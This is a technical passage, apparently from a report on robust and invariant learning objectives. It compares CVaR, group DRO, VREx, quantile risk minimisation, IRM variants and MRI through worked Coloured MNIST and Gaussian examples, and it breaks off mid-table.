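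Both datasets have only two groups, and the finite-sample formula weights them equally, so CVaR already equals the larger risk at α = 0.5. All five settings from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore define the same objective, and any differences in their results must come from the optimisation or the tuning of the regularisation.

Another experiment used the Adult dataset with a sensitive attribute so fine-grained that nearly every person formed a separate group. The model's scores varied less across people at α = 0.9 than at α = 0.1. None of the experiments tested a model on a group absent from training, because the aim was fairness between known groups.

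### Why CVaR keeps the colour rule

Minimising CVaR can reduce the gap between group risks, but only as a side effect of lowering the largest ones. On Coloured MNIST, the colour rule has risks of 0.10 and 0.20 in the training environments, and the shape rule has a risk of 0.25 in both. With equal weights, the colour rule's CVaR rises from 0.15 at α = 0 to 0.20 at α = 0.5 and stays there. The shape rule's CVaR is always 0.25, so CVaR-fairness selects the colour rule for every α.

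Weighting the two environments differently would not change this. Colour has the lower risk in both, so any monotone aggregator, including every one that satisfies the seven properties, gives it the lower value. An objective that combines the training risks into one number and prefers shape must therefore violate monotonicity.

Mixing the two rules does not help either, because following colour more often lowers both risks. In environment B, no rule based on the two bits has an error below colour's 0.20. The colour rule is therefore also the exact solution for group DRO, even though its two risks differ by a factor of two.

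At α = 0.5, CVaR exceeds the mean risk by 0.05 for the colour rule and by zero for the shape rule, so this deviation alone would favour the shape rule. Minimising CVaR still selects the colour rule because its mean risk is 0.10 lower, which outweighs the deviation.

That outcome is reasonable for fairness between these two groups, because switching to shape would increase errors in both. Williamson and Menon justify monotonicity on the same grounds, that the overall risk should not increase when the risks of all subgroups decrease. The same property is a drawback when the groups stand in for unseen environments, because the objective does not include the test environment.

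The Gaussian system gives the same result in Arjovsky and colleagues' special case. The ERM predictor has a much lower risk than X1 alone in both training environments, so no monotone aggregator can rank X1 alone above it. Group DRO moves slightly further from X1 than ERM does, with a weight of 20/21 on X2 compared with 15/16, because X2 is relatively more useful in the noisier environment. With v2 = 100 and vY = 10, group DRO's risk is about 91, slightly above ERM's 88.

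### When the largest risks tie

Minimising the largest risk sometimes equalises the risks. Suppose that there are two environments, A and B, that both risks are convex in the parameters, and that the minimax solution has a higher risk in B than in A. B would still have the higher risk after a sufficiently small change to the parameters, so any such change that lowered B's risk would also lower the maximum. No such change can exist at the minimax solution, which by convexity must therefore minimise B's risk. The minimax solution thus has equal risks unless one environment has the higher risk even at its own optimum. With more than two environments, if none has the largest risk at its own optimum, the same reasoning shows only that at least two tie for the largest risk, and the others may have lower risks.

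On Coloured MNIST, the colour rule is optimal for B, and B is still the worst environment under that rule. If colour's error rate in B were 0.35 instead of 0.20, the best rule for B would be shape, with a risk of 0.25 in both environments, and group DRO would select it. ERM would still select colour, whose pooled error would be 0.225. CVaR with equal weights would switch from colour to shape at α = 1/6. Above that value, the cap allows a weight of more than 0.6 on B, and colour is wrong more than 25% of the time in a mixture with that weight.

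Group DRO can thus reject a shifting feature when that feature already predicts less accurately than the invariant one in some training environment, but it cannot extrapolate from a decline in reliability alone.

Equal risks do not show that the model has dropped a feature, however. Suppose that colour's error rates are again 0.10 in A and 0.20 in B, but shape's are 0.25 in A and 0.05 in B. Each environment then has a lower risk than the other under its own best rule, which is colour in A and shape in B. The minimax solution follows colour in two thirds of the cases where colour and shape disagree, and has a risk of 0.15 in both environments. The risks are equal because colour's higher error rate in B offsets shape's higher error rate in A.

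Label noise can also prevent the group losses from being equal. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that group DRO ideally ends with the same loss in every group, but only if the groups have similar amounts of label noise. If one group is much noisier, the learner either overfits the noise or ends with unequal losses. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* finds that large networks can achieve a low loss on the worst training group but a much higher loss on new examples from that group, unless training includes enough regularisation.

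### Groups that isolate the shifting feature

Group DRO is nevertheless a common remedy for spurious features, because its users often define the groups differently. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* explains that the groups can be arbitrary, but for this purpose they follow the spurious correlation. In the example of cows and camels, the four groups would be cows on pasture, cows in the desert, camels on pasture and camels in the desert.

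For Coloured MNIST, one would pool both training environments and divide the images by label and colour. The colour rule is then always right in the two groups where colour matches the label and always wrong in the other two, so its largest risk is 1. Group DRO now selects the shape rule, which has a risk of 0.25 in all four groups because the label noise is independent of the colour noise.

CVaR does the same at a moderate α. The groups in which colour is wrong make up 15% of the pooled images. With population weights, the CVaR of the colour rule is therefore 0.15/(1 − α) until it reaches 1, and it exceeds 0.25 once α is above 0.4.

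Monotonicity still holds here, but colour no longer has the lower risk in every group. However, this approach requires someone to know which feature is spurious and to record it for every training image. Objectives that compare environments need only a record of where each example came from.

### From CVaR to MM-REx

MM-REx takes up where CVaR stops. With k written for 1 − m·λ_min, its objective is

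mean + k·(largest risk − mean)

CVaR's upper limit, the largest risk, is the case k = 1. A negative λ_min gives a k above 1.

By the monotonicity test, the objective is monotone up to k = 1 but not immediately above it. Every environment except the worst has weight λ_min, so when λ_min is negative, a small increase in the risk of one of these other environments lowers the objective.

On Coloured MNIST, the objective selects shape over colour when λ_min is below −0.5, or equivalently when k is above 2. When k is between 1 and 2, it still selects colour, even though it is no longer monotone and the training problem is therefore no longer guaranteed to be convex.

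For the colour rule, half the VREx objective equals this objective with k = β/40. VREx gives colour and shape equal scores at β = 80, which corresponds to k = 2.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* credits Williamson and Menon with using the absolute difference between risks as a measure of unfairness, and observes that for two environments this corresponds to MM-REx. The correspondence holds for Williamson and Menon's standard-deviation example, but not for CVaR-fairness, the objective they recommend, because CVaR-fairness never goes beyond k = 1. For two equally weighted groups, the multiplier λ in the standard-deviation example equals k, so their axioms exclude every k above 1, the range in which equal risks can score better than unequal risks that are both lower.

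The networks trained on Coloured MNIST for *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* show the same divergence. Among the penalties tried, β = 100 gave the lowest worst-case risk in the two training environments, so group DRO would select that solution. Increasing the penalty made performance more even across environments with other colour error rates, but raised the training risks.

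### Minimising a quantile of the risks

CVaR averages the risks beyond a quantile. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* proposes minimising the α-quantile itself, known in finance as the value at risk. The method assumes that training and test environments are random draws from one distribution, such as a distribution over hospitals. At α = 0.9, it minimises the risk level that the predictor does not exceed in nine out of ten hospitals. At α = 0.5, it minimises the median risk, and at α = 1 the worst-case risk, ignoring environments that have zero probability.

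A quantile does not depend on how large the risks above it are. In the five-group example, the 0.8-quantile is 0.20, because four of the five groups have a risk of at most 0.20. If the worst group's risk rose from 0.33 to 0.90, this quantile would stay the same, but CVaR at the same level would rise to 0.90.

With real data, the distribution of risks is unknown, so one has to estimate it from the risks in the training environments. The simplest estimate gives each training risk equal probability. A quantile of this estimated distribution never exceeds the largest training risk, and it is monotone in the training risks. The quantile is 0.10 or 0.20 for the colour rule, depending on α, and 0.25 for the shape rule, so the colour rule has the lower quantile at every α.

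The method can reject colour only because it smooths the estimate. Its standard version places a small Gaussian curve around each training risk and adds up the curves, a technique called kernel density estimation. The resulting distribution extends beyond the largest training risk, and the more the risks vary, the further it extends. A simpler version fits one Gaussian to all the risks, which turns the objective into

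mean + z_α·(standard deviation of the risks)

where z_α is the α-quantile of a standard Gaussian, for example 1.64 at α = 0.95. This is the objective that Xie and colleagues derived by letting the environment weights turn negative, with z_α in place of λ. As α approaches 1, z_α grows without limit and forces the risks to become equal.

The colour rule's standard deviation is 0.05 when the variance is computed by dividing by the number of environments, as in VREx. The shape rule then does better when z_α exceeds 2, which corresponds to α above about 0.977. The paper instead divides by one less than the number of environments, as is usual when estimating from a sample. This raises the colour rule's standard deviation to 0.071 and lowers the threshold for α to about 0.921.

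| Objective on Coloured MNIST | Shape wins when |
|---|---|
| CVaR or quantile of the training risks | never |
| Quantile of a fitted Gaussian, standard deviation 0.05 | α > 0.977 |
| CVaR of the same Gaussian | α > 0.942 |
| Quantile of a fitted Gaussian, standard deviation 0.071 | α > 0.921 |
| Quantile of the kernel density estimate | α > 0.884 |

The last row sets the width of the curves with the "Gaussian-optimal" rule, one of two rules in the paper. CVaR appears twice in the table, and only the version with a fitted Gaussian can reject colour. The choice between a quantile and a tail average therefore matters less than whether the estimated distribution extends beyond the observed risks.

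In principle, α is easier to interpret than β or λ_min because it is the probability of staying within the risk level, but this interpretation depends on having many environments. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* proves that the estimated quantile approaches the true one as both the number of environments and the number of examples in each grow. With two environments, the thresholds in the table range from 0.884 to 0.977 for the same predictors, depending only on how one fits the curve.

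The probabilistic account also does not cover the Coloured MNIST test environment. The colour rule's risk there, 0.90, is more than ten standard deviations above the mean of the fitted Gaussian, even with the larger standard deviation. If training and test environments came from that distribution, such a test environment would almost never occur, and the colour rule would usually be the better choice. A high α helps here because it strongly penalises unequal risks, not because the fitted distribution predicts the test environment.

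### Later fairness objectives and audits

Recent work on fairness extends the link to financial risk measures. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues, 2026) starts from the weight form of CVaR, which caps each group's weight, and also limits the total distance of the weights from a reference distribution. Removing this second limit gives back CVaR. (The paper's α equals 1 − α in this report's notation.)

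They then prove upper bounds on the resulting risk for new data from the same groups, and their training algorithm minimises these bounds. An earlier CVaR bound of this type applied only when each example was its own group. The new bounds also cover groups with many examples, which is the relevant case for environments. They account for sampling error within known groups, but do not cover a group in which features relate differently to labels.

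Dentcheva and Tian (2025), in *Robust and Fair Multi-Class Classification via Systemic Risk*, use one risk measure to summarise the losses within each class and another to combine the results across classes. One option for the second measure is the mean of the class risks plus κ times the average amount by which they exceed it, counting risks below the mean as zero. Another mixes the mean with CVaR. In their experiments with corrupted training data, the resulting classifiers performed better on new data than those that minimised the expected loss, and achieved fairness between groups with little loss of accuracy.

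Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, extend the approach to several sensitive attributes at once, including groups defined by their combinations. They rely on the penalty implicit in the risk measure rather than forcing the group risks to be equal. They report high accuracy, with fairness equal to or better than that of competing methods.

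These aggregators are coherent risk measures, so they are convex and monotone. Dentcheva and Tian recall that every such measure equals a worst-case weighted average over some set of non-negative weights. On Coloured MNIST, colour is the better rule under any such weights. With two equally weighted environments, the mean-plus-excess aggregator gives colour a value of 0.15 + 0.025·κ. It would favour shape only if κ exceeded 4, but coherence requires κ to be at most 1.

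CVaR can also measure unfairness without serving as a training objective. In *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023) consider an auditor who checks a finished model for performance differences between many groups. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 groups. The usual measure is the largest gap between a group's performance and the average. They prove that any reliable test of this measure on independent random samples needs a number of examples that grows in proportion to the number of groups.

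Replacing the largest gap with the CVaR of the gaps reduces this number to at most the square root of the number of groups, which is 32 instead of 1,024 in the example. Each figure is multiplied by a factor that depends on the size of the gap to detect. If the auditor can choose which groups to sample, the required number need not depend on the number of groups at all. Fewer samples are needed because the CVaR audit allows large gaps in a small share of groups. CVaR is never larger than the maximum, so a model can pass the audit even if a few groups fare much worse than average.

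Monteiro Paes and colleagues apply CVaR to the gaps rather than to the risks themselves, so their measure ranks the two rules on Coloured MNIST in the opposite order from CVaR-fairness. The colour rule's error rate differs from its average by 0.05 in each training environment, while the shape rule's does not vary, so an auditor using this measure would flag the colour rule and pass the shape rule.

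## Matching optimal classifiers instead of losses

VREx drops colour on Coloured MNIST because colour's error rate differs between the training environments. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) drops it because the best way to use colour differs between them. A model that predicts from colour alone should assign 90% probability to the label colour indicates in environment A and 80% in B, whereas a model that predicts from shape alone should assign 75% in both. Both criteria exclude colour here, but they measure different properties of the risk, so each allows some predictors that the other excludes.

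### The two-level problem

IRM splits a predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns those features into a prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues minimise

R_1(w∘Φ) + … + R_m(w∘Φ)

under the constraint that, in every training environment, no other classifier on Φ has a lower risk than w. The problem has two levels because checking the constraint means solving a separate minimisation in each environment. The constraint puts no limit on the risks themselves. It compares w only with classifiers that receive the same features.

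The classifier that minimises expected cross-entropy outputs the true log-odds, the natural logarithm of one label's probability divided by the other's. On Coloured MNIST, shape and colour indicate the wrong label independently of each other, so the log-odds given both features are the sum of the log-odds given each. The table gives the log-odds of the label that the feature indicates, except in the last two rows, which give the log-odds of the label that shape indicates.

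| Features | A | B | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 2.20 | 1.39 | −2.20 |
| Shape | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Both, when they agree | 3.30 | 2.48 | −1.10 |
| Both, when they disagree | −1.10 | −0.29 | 3.30 |

No classifier on colour alone, or on shape and colour together, is optimal in both A and B. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* checks every grouping of the inputs and finds only two predictors that meet the constraint. One uses shape with log-odds of 1.10, and the other always gives each label a probability of 50%. A representation that records only whether shape and colour agree also meets the constraint, but it carries no information about the label, so it leads to the 50% predictor. IRM selects the shape predictor because it has the lower risk.

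The result depends on using a loss that takes confidence into account. Under the zero-one loss, the best colour-based classifier follows colour in both A and B, so IRM would accept it. VREx can use error rates directly because the colour rule's error rates, 0.10 and 0.20, differ.

### From a constraint to a gradient penalty

Solving the two-level problem exactly is impractical for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty. The first penalty they consider is the squared distance between w and the best linear classifier in each environment. In the Gaussian system with vY = 10 and v2 = 1, let the representation be X1 together with c·X2, and let w use X1 only. The best weight on c·X2 is (10/11)/c, which grows as c shrinks. The squared distance is about 8,265 at c = 0.01 but zero at c = 0, where the representation no longer contains X2. The penalty therefore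 rises as an optimiser shrinks c towards the right answer, and falls only when c reaches zero.

The gradient of the risk with respect to w avoids this jump. It is zero exactly when a linear w is optimal, and in the same example its squared length (for half the squared error) is 100·c², which falls smoothly to zero. One loophole remains. Shrinking the features and enlarging w to compensate leaves every prediction unchanged but makes the gradient as small as one likes. Arjovsky and colleagues close it by fixing w, and they show that for linear predictors a single number, w = 1, is enough. The representation then becomes the whole predictor f, and the objective, IRMv1, is

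sum over e of { R_e(f) + λ·(slope_e)² }

where slope_e is the derivative of R_e(w·f) with respect to w at w = 1. It measures whether multiplying all of the model's outputs by a common factor would lower the risk in environment e. If the slope is zero, the outputs already have the right overall scale there.

For squared loss the condition takes two lines. With half the squared error as the loss, the risk of the rescaled predictor is

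R_e(w·f) = ½·E_e[(w·f − Y)²]

and its derivative with respect to w is E_e[f·(w·f − Y)]. Setting w = 1 gives the condition

E_e[f·(f − Y)] = 0 in every environment.

Suppose the labels on Coloured MNIST are −1 and 1, and f predicts c or −c according to colour. The mean of f² is then c², and the mean of f·Y is 0.8c in A and 0.6c in B. Apart from the useless c = 0, the slope is zero only at c = 0.8 in A and c = 0.6 in B. If f uses shape instead, the mean of f·Y is 0.5c in both environments, so the slope is zero in both at c = 0.5.

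Arjovsky and colleagues estimate the penalty by drawing two batches from each environment and multiplying their slopes, which gives the right value on average. Squaring the slope from one batch would overestimate the penalty, because noise in the slope adds to its square.

### The level of the risk and its slope

VREx equalizes the risk across environments, while IRMv1 makes the slope of the risk zero in each one. The table shows the risk and its slope for four predictors on Coloured MNIST, again with labels of −1 and 1 and half the squared error as the loss.

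| Predictor | Risk in A | Risk in B | Slope in A | Slope in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, ±0.7 | 0.185 | 0.325 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Shape, ±0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| Shape, ±0.9 | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Always 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The colour predictor in the first row is the best one for the pooled data. Its risks differ by 0.14 between A and B, and so do its slopes, because both differences come from the mean of f·Y, which is 0.56 in A and 0.42 in B. Either penalty can therefore detect the shift. The overconfident shape predictor in the third row has equal risks, so its variance penalty is zero and only the ERM term corrects the overconfidence, whereas IRMv1 penalises it directly.

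The methods differ most clearly in how they treat label noise. In the Gaussian special case, the predictor that uses X1 alone has risks of 10 and 20 in the two environments, so VREx penalises it. IRM does not penalise it, because the noise in Y is independent of X1 and its slope is therefore zero in both environments. VREx thus assumes that a good predictor can do equally well everywhere, while IRM assumes only that the average label for given features stays the same.

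IRM and VREx also differ under covariate shift. When the shift is purely covariate, there is no unstable feature to drop, so IRM adds nothing to a flexible enough ERM model. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* considers this a weakness of IRM, because VREx still pushes a model to improve on inputs that are rare in training but may become common.

IRM can miss differences in an invariant predictor's risk between environments, as an example in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows. Two features, X1 and X2, take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment, the mean label is 0.3·X1 given X1 and 0.3·X2 given X2, so each feature alone gives an invariant predictor, although the mean given both features changes. X1 has a fixed distribution, but X2 equals 0 with probability 1/3 + 2θ, where θ varies between environments. X2 doesn't help predict the label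 when it equals 0, so the risk of the X2 predictor is 0.47 + 0.09·θ, while the risk of the X1 predictor is always 0.47.

If θ is negative in all training environments, IRM selects X2. As θ approaches 1/3, X2 is almost always 0, and a predictor using it does no better than a constant. Requiring equal risks would favour X1. But with training values of θ = −0.10 and −0.05, the risks of the X2 predictor are 0.461 and 0.4655. This gap is so small that VREx selects X1 only when β exceeds about 2,700.

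Both methods need known environments and an informative split. Dividing one dataset at random gives every predictor nearly the same risk and slope in each part, so neither penalty rules out any predictor. Splitting by an arbitrary variable can create correlations that destroy the invariance of a good feature. Both methods also add a penalty to ERM, whose weight (λ or β) needs tuning.

Like VREx, IRMv1 relies on the ERM term to rule out constant predictions. Always predicting 0 gives a slope of zero, even when a different constant would predict better.

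### Zero slopes that keep the shifting feature

IRMv1 imposes a much weaker condition than IRM. Under squared loss, full IRM requires the predictor to be calibrated, meaning that for every value f, the mean label among inputs with prediction f equals f. IRMv1 requires only that the errors, multiplied by f, average to zero, so overconfidence on some inputs can cancel underconfidence on others.

Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether a predictor could exploit this gap and still have a low enough risk to be selected. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that one can, using the two-bit version of Coloured MNIST with different error rates. Shape is wrong 10% of the time in every environment. Colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment, so shape is the better feature even in training.

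Each predictor in the next table is a weighted sum of the two bits. The first two columns give its output when shape indicates the label 1, and the rest give its risk.

| Predictor | Colour agrees | Colour disagrees | Training, 20% | Training, 25% | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, λ → ∞ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
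| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 relies on colour more than ERM does and has a higher test risk. Increasing λ increases both, because the solution moves steadily from the ERM predictor to the one in the third row. All three non-zero predictors still give the label that shape indicates, so their error rates are identical in this idealised setting, and their test risks differ only because their confidence differs.

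In the environment where colour is wrong 20% of the time, the mean label is 0.946 when both bits indicate 1 and 0.385 when only the shape bit does. The IRMv1 predictor outputs 0.956 and 0.294, so it is slightly overconfident on the 74% of inputs where the bits agree and clearly underconfident on the other 26%. Multiplied by f, the two errors contribute about 0.007 and −0.007, and so cancel.

To find all such solutions, write f = w1·X1 + w2·X2, where X1 is now the shape bit and X2 the colour bit, both coded as −1 or 1. Let a be 1 minus twice shape's error rate, and b the same for colour. Then the mean of f² is w1² + w2² + 2·w1·w2·a·b, the mean of f·Y is w1·a + w2·b, and the condition sets them equal. Subtracting the equations for two environments with different b leaves

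2·w1·w2·a = w2

so either w2 = 0, which gives the shape predictor or the zero predictor, or w1 = 1/(2a). In the second case, substitution gives w2² = 1/2 − 1/(4a²). This is positive only if a² > 1/2, that is, if shape's error rate is below 14.6% or above 85.4%. (*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* credits this derivation to Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM.) In the original Coloured MNIST the rate is 25%, so the extra solutions do not exist and IRMv1 finds shape. For the logistic loss, the binary form of cross-entropy, the same failure appears when shape's error rate is below about 7.7%.

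Adding more environments of the same kind does not remove the problem. With shape's error rate fixed, the slope is a linear function of colour's error rate, so a predictor whose slope is zero at two rates has zero slope at all of them, including the test rate of 90%. IRMv1 therefore cannot rule out the unwanted predictor. It selects that predictor as long as colour's average error rate in training is below about 29%, however many environments there are. Between 29% and 71% it selects shape, and above 71% it selects a mirror-image solution that uses colour with the opposite sign.

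Because risk is linear in colour's error rate, a predictor with the same risk at two error rates has the same risk at every rate, including 50%, where colour is pure noise. The best predictor at 50% uses shape alone, so the shape-only predictor has the lowest risk of all equal-risk predictors. Zero slopes don't guarantee this, because the risk can still change with colour's error rate while the slope stays at zero.

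VREx needs a strong penalty to use this advantage. The unwanted predictor's risks, 0.151 and 0.167, are so close that VREx ranks shape above that predictor only when β exceeds about 610.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* also examines how sampling noise affects the exact constraint. In its example, shape mispredicts the label 25% of the time in all three environments, while colour does so 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. The constraint then yields the shape predictor. But if the rates change by at most half a percentage point, as they might in a finite sample, only the zero predictor satisfies the constraint. IRMv1 is robust to such changes at moderate λ, but its solution abruptly drops to zero as λ grows. Xiao and Madhyastha (2021), in *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation*, also find that small changes to the optimal regressor can destabilise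 IRMv1 and make it perform worse than ERM in new environments. They also report problems with scaling.

Full IRM can also fail when there are many features or little overlap between environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves for a linear model that, under mild conditions, some predictor satisfies the constraint using only shifting features and has a lower training risk than the best invariant predictor. In the nonlinear case, a classifier can come extremely close to the optimum and still rely on shifting features for most test inputs. That construction uses environments whose inputs barely overlap, so the representation can in effect detect inputs from the training environments and work well only on those.

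### Adding equal risks to the gradient penalty

The unwanted predictor has unequal risks, so a variance penalty can detect it. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) combines three objectives under the name IRMX: the average training risk, the IRMv1 penalty and the variance of the risks.

In their motivating case, shape is again wrong 10% of the time, but colour is wrong 11% of the time in one environment and 40% in the other. The unwanted predictor has risks of 0.121 and 0.217, and its average of 0.169 is below shape's 0.18. Both predictors have a gradient penalty of zero, so no choice of λ makes IRMv1 rank shape first. VREx penalises the variance of the risks instead, and with the environments this far apart, a coefficient of about 10 is enough to rank shape first.

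Chen and colleagues prove that IRMX recovers the predictors of full IRM on the two-bit environments, whatever the fixed error rate of shape. Squared loss with labels −1 and 1 illustrates why. The risk is half the mean of f², minus the mean of f·Y, plus a constant, and its slope as f is rescaled is the mean of f² minus the mean of f·Y. If the risks and slopes are both equal across environments, subtracting one from the other shows that the mean of f² is equal too, and therefore so is the mean of f·Y. For a weighted sum of the bits, the mean of f·Y is w1·a + w2·b, where a and b are the means of the first and second bits times Y. This sum cannot be equal for two values of b unless w2 = 0.

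The theorem does not show that the gradient penalty is necessary. Requiring the risks to be exactly equal and as low as possible already selects shape on these environments, by the argument about colour at 50%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their proposition covers only the ideal case and defend keeping IRMv1 on empirical grounds.

One of their demonstrations is a regression problem in which Y = sin(X1) + 1 and X2 is irrelevant. Two training environments cover different regions of the plane but overlap for X1 between −2 and 2. In that range the prediction should not depend on X2, but it does under IRMv1 or VREx alone. Their combined method nearly removes the dependence.

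That method, PAIR, includes an optimiser as well as the three objectives, because a weighted sum with fixed coefficients cannot reach every useful compromise between objectives when the set of achievable values is not convex. PAIR first trains with ERM, then adjusts the coefficients at each step to keep the objectives close to chosen proportions. In most experiments, the relative preferences were 1 for the average risk, 10^10 for the IRMv1 penalty and 10^12 for the variance. On Coloured MNIST, the plain weighted sum of the three terms did slightly worse than VREx alone, so the optimiser matters in practice.

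### Conditioning on the label

The mean of f·Y, which removed colour in the last derivation, can serve as a constraint by itself. Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, arrive at it by reversing IRM. IRM keeps the mean label fixed for each prediction. Their principle, MRI, keeps the mean prediction fixed for each label:

E_e[f | Y] is the same in every environment.

On Coloured MNIST, a colour predictor that outputs c or −c has a mean output of 0.8c for images labelled 1 in A and 0.6c in B, so it fails the constraint unless c is zero. A shape predictor has a mean output of 0.5c in both environments, so it satisfies the constraint for every c. The constraint therefore determines only which feature to use, and minimising the risk determines the confidence.

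The practical version, MRI-v1, requires the mean of f·Y to be equal across environments. Huh and Baidya trace the failure of IRMv1 to the quantity it compares this mean with. Full IRM compares the mean label with f itself, which is the same in every environment. IRMv1 compares the mean of f·Y with the mean of f², which can change between environments, so slopes of zero in two environments no longer imply that anything else is equal between them.

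If the predictors are weighted sums of the two bits and the loss is squared, we can list exactly which predictors satisfy each constraint besides those that give colour no weight.

| Held equal across environments | Predictors that keep colour |
|---|---|
| Risk (VREx) | shape weight 1/a, any colour weight |
| Slope, at any common value | shape weight 1/(2a), any colour weight |
| Slope, at zero (IRMv1) | shape weight 1/(2a), two colour weights, if a² > 1/2 |
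| Mean of f·Y (MRI-v1) | none |

Equal risks alone therefore do not prove that a model has stopped using colour. With a = 0.8, any predictor with a shape weight of 1.25 has equal risks, however much weight it gives to colour. These predictors are overconfident, so even the best of them has a risk of 0.28, compared with 0.18 for the shape predictor. Relaxing IRMv1 to require only that the slopes match does not help either, as Huh and Baidya observe in a similar regression example.

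The MRI-v1 constraint is also linear in the predictor's weights, so training a linear predictor with a convex loss has a single optimum, whereas IRMv1's quadratic constraints leave several isolated optima. Huh and Baidya prove that in linear models MRI-v1 eliminates every shifting feature if there are more training environments than shifting dimensions and the environments differ in sufficiently varied ways.

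These results assume that the label distribution is the same in every environment. The Gaussian special case violates this, because the variance of Y is 20 in one environment and 40 in the other. For the correct predictor, X1, the mean of f·Y is 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second, so MRI-v1 rejects it. The only linear predictors that pass are uncorrelated with Y, and the best of those is the zero predictor.

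Arjovsky and colleagues had already raised a related objection to methods that match the whole distribution of features given the label. Such methods would succeed on Coloured MNIST, where the mix of digits is constant, but could fail if the mix differed between environments. MRI matches only a mean, but that mean can change for the same reason. If a network ignores colour but is more confident about sevens than about fives, which share a label, its mean output for that label will be higher in an environment with more sevens.

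### Extrapolating the gradient penalty

*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) keeps IRMv1's gradient penalty but applies the extrapolation used in MM-REx and VREx to that penalty instead of to the risk.

They start from a theorem about models that fit the training data well. If the training risks sum to at most δ, the squared slope in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L bounds how quickly the slope changes with w. This holds because a risk cannot be negative, and if a risk near zero had a steep slope, a small change in w would take it below zero. A large network that fits similar training environments through a shifting feature can therefore have a tiny penalty in training and a large one in the test environment.

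Yoshida and Slavakis want the penalty to cover environments beyond the training ones. MM-REx can extrapolate risks because a risk is linear in the data distribution, but the IRMv1 penalty squares an average and is not. They therefore square the slope for each example first and average afterwards. The result, J_e, is linear in the distribution and never smaller than the original penalty. They then propose two replacements for it:

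(1 − m·α_min)·(largest J_e) + α_min·(sum of J_e)

sum of J_e + γ·Var(J_1, …, J_m)

The bound α_min works like λ_min in MM-REx, and γ works like β in VREx. In the paper's experiments on simulated data and four image datasets, both versions outperformed existing variants of IRM.

J_e squares each image's slope before averaging, so for half the squared error it is the mean of f²·(f − Y)². On Coloured MNIST, the colour predictor with outputs of ±0.7 has a J_e of 0.181 in A and 0.319 in B, and the shape predictor with outputs of ±0.5 has 0.1875 in both. The new penalties favour shape in this comparison, and extrapolation widens the difference. But shape's value is no longer zero, because each wrongly labelled image contributes a large squared slope that correctly labelled images cannot cancel. With noisy labels, a very large λ therefore pushes the model towards predicting 0 everywhere, whereas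 the original penalty would leave the shape predictor unchanged.

Both new penalties, like the variance of the risks, vanish once a network has memorised every training label, because J_e is then zero in every environment.

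## When equal risks remove a shifting feature

VREx and MM-REx push a model towards equal training risks, and on Coloured MNIST the best predictor with equal risks uses only shape. A short proof shows why, and what the training environments must provide for equal risks to remove a shifting feature.

### A proof from the linearity of risk

An affine combination of the training distributions is a weighted sum whose weights w_1, …, w_m add up to one, with negative weights allowed. Because risk is linear in the distribution, the risk of a predictor f under such a combination is

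w_1·R_1(f) + … + w_m·R_m(f)

If f has the same risk r in every training environment, its risk under any affine combination of the training distributions, with weights w_1, …, w_m, is r·(w_1 + … + w_m) = r, because the weights sum to 1. This holds however far the combination lies from the data.

On Coloured MNIST, weights of −3 on A and 4 on B give colour an error rate of −3 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.20 = 0.50. This combination is a valid distribution because A and B differ only in the reliability of colour. In this extrapolated environment, shape still disagrees with the label in 25% of the images, and colour is random. No rule can have an error below 0.25 there, so a predictor with equal risks in A and B cannot have an error below 0.25 in training either. Only the shape rule reaches this bound, because every pairing of shape and colour occurs in the extrapolated environment, and a rule that departs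 from shape on any of them makes more errors.

The same argument works for any invariant predictor h that meets two conditions:

- h has equal risks in the training environments.
- Some affine combination of the training distributions is a valid distribution in which the shifting features add nothing, so that no predictor beats h.

Any equal-risk predictor f has the same risk under that combination as it has in training, and the same is true of h. Since h has the lowest risk under that combination, f cannot have a lower risk than h in training.

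IRM's zero slopes also carry over to every affine combination, and Chen and colleagues use this to explain why IRM should extrapolate. But this does not show that a predictor using other features would be worse, and the argument for equal risks needs that comparison.

### Four shifts in the Gaussian system

In the three-variable Gaussian system, one can check the conditions by hand from the risk of the predictor a·X1 + b·X2:

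R = (1 − a − b)²·v1 + (1 − b)²·vY + b²·v2

The table gives the weights (a, b) that each method selects with unlimited data from two equally large environments. Variances not listed in the first column are 1 in both. The table uses CVaR at its upper limit, where it equals the largest risk. VREx selects the predictor with the lowest risk among those whose risks are exactly equal in the two environments.

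| What changes | ERM | CVaR | VREx | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2 from 0.1 to 1 | (0.35, 0.65) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| v1 from 1 to 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| vY from 1 to 2 | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.33, 0.67) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
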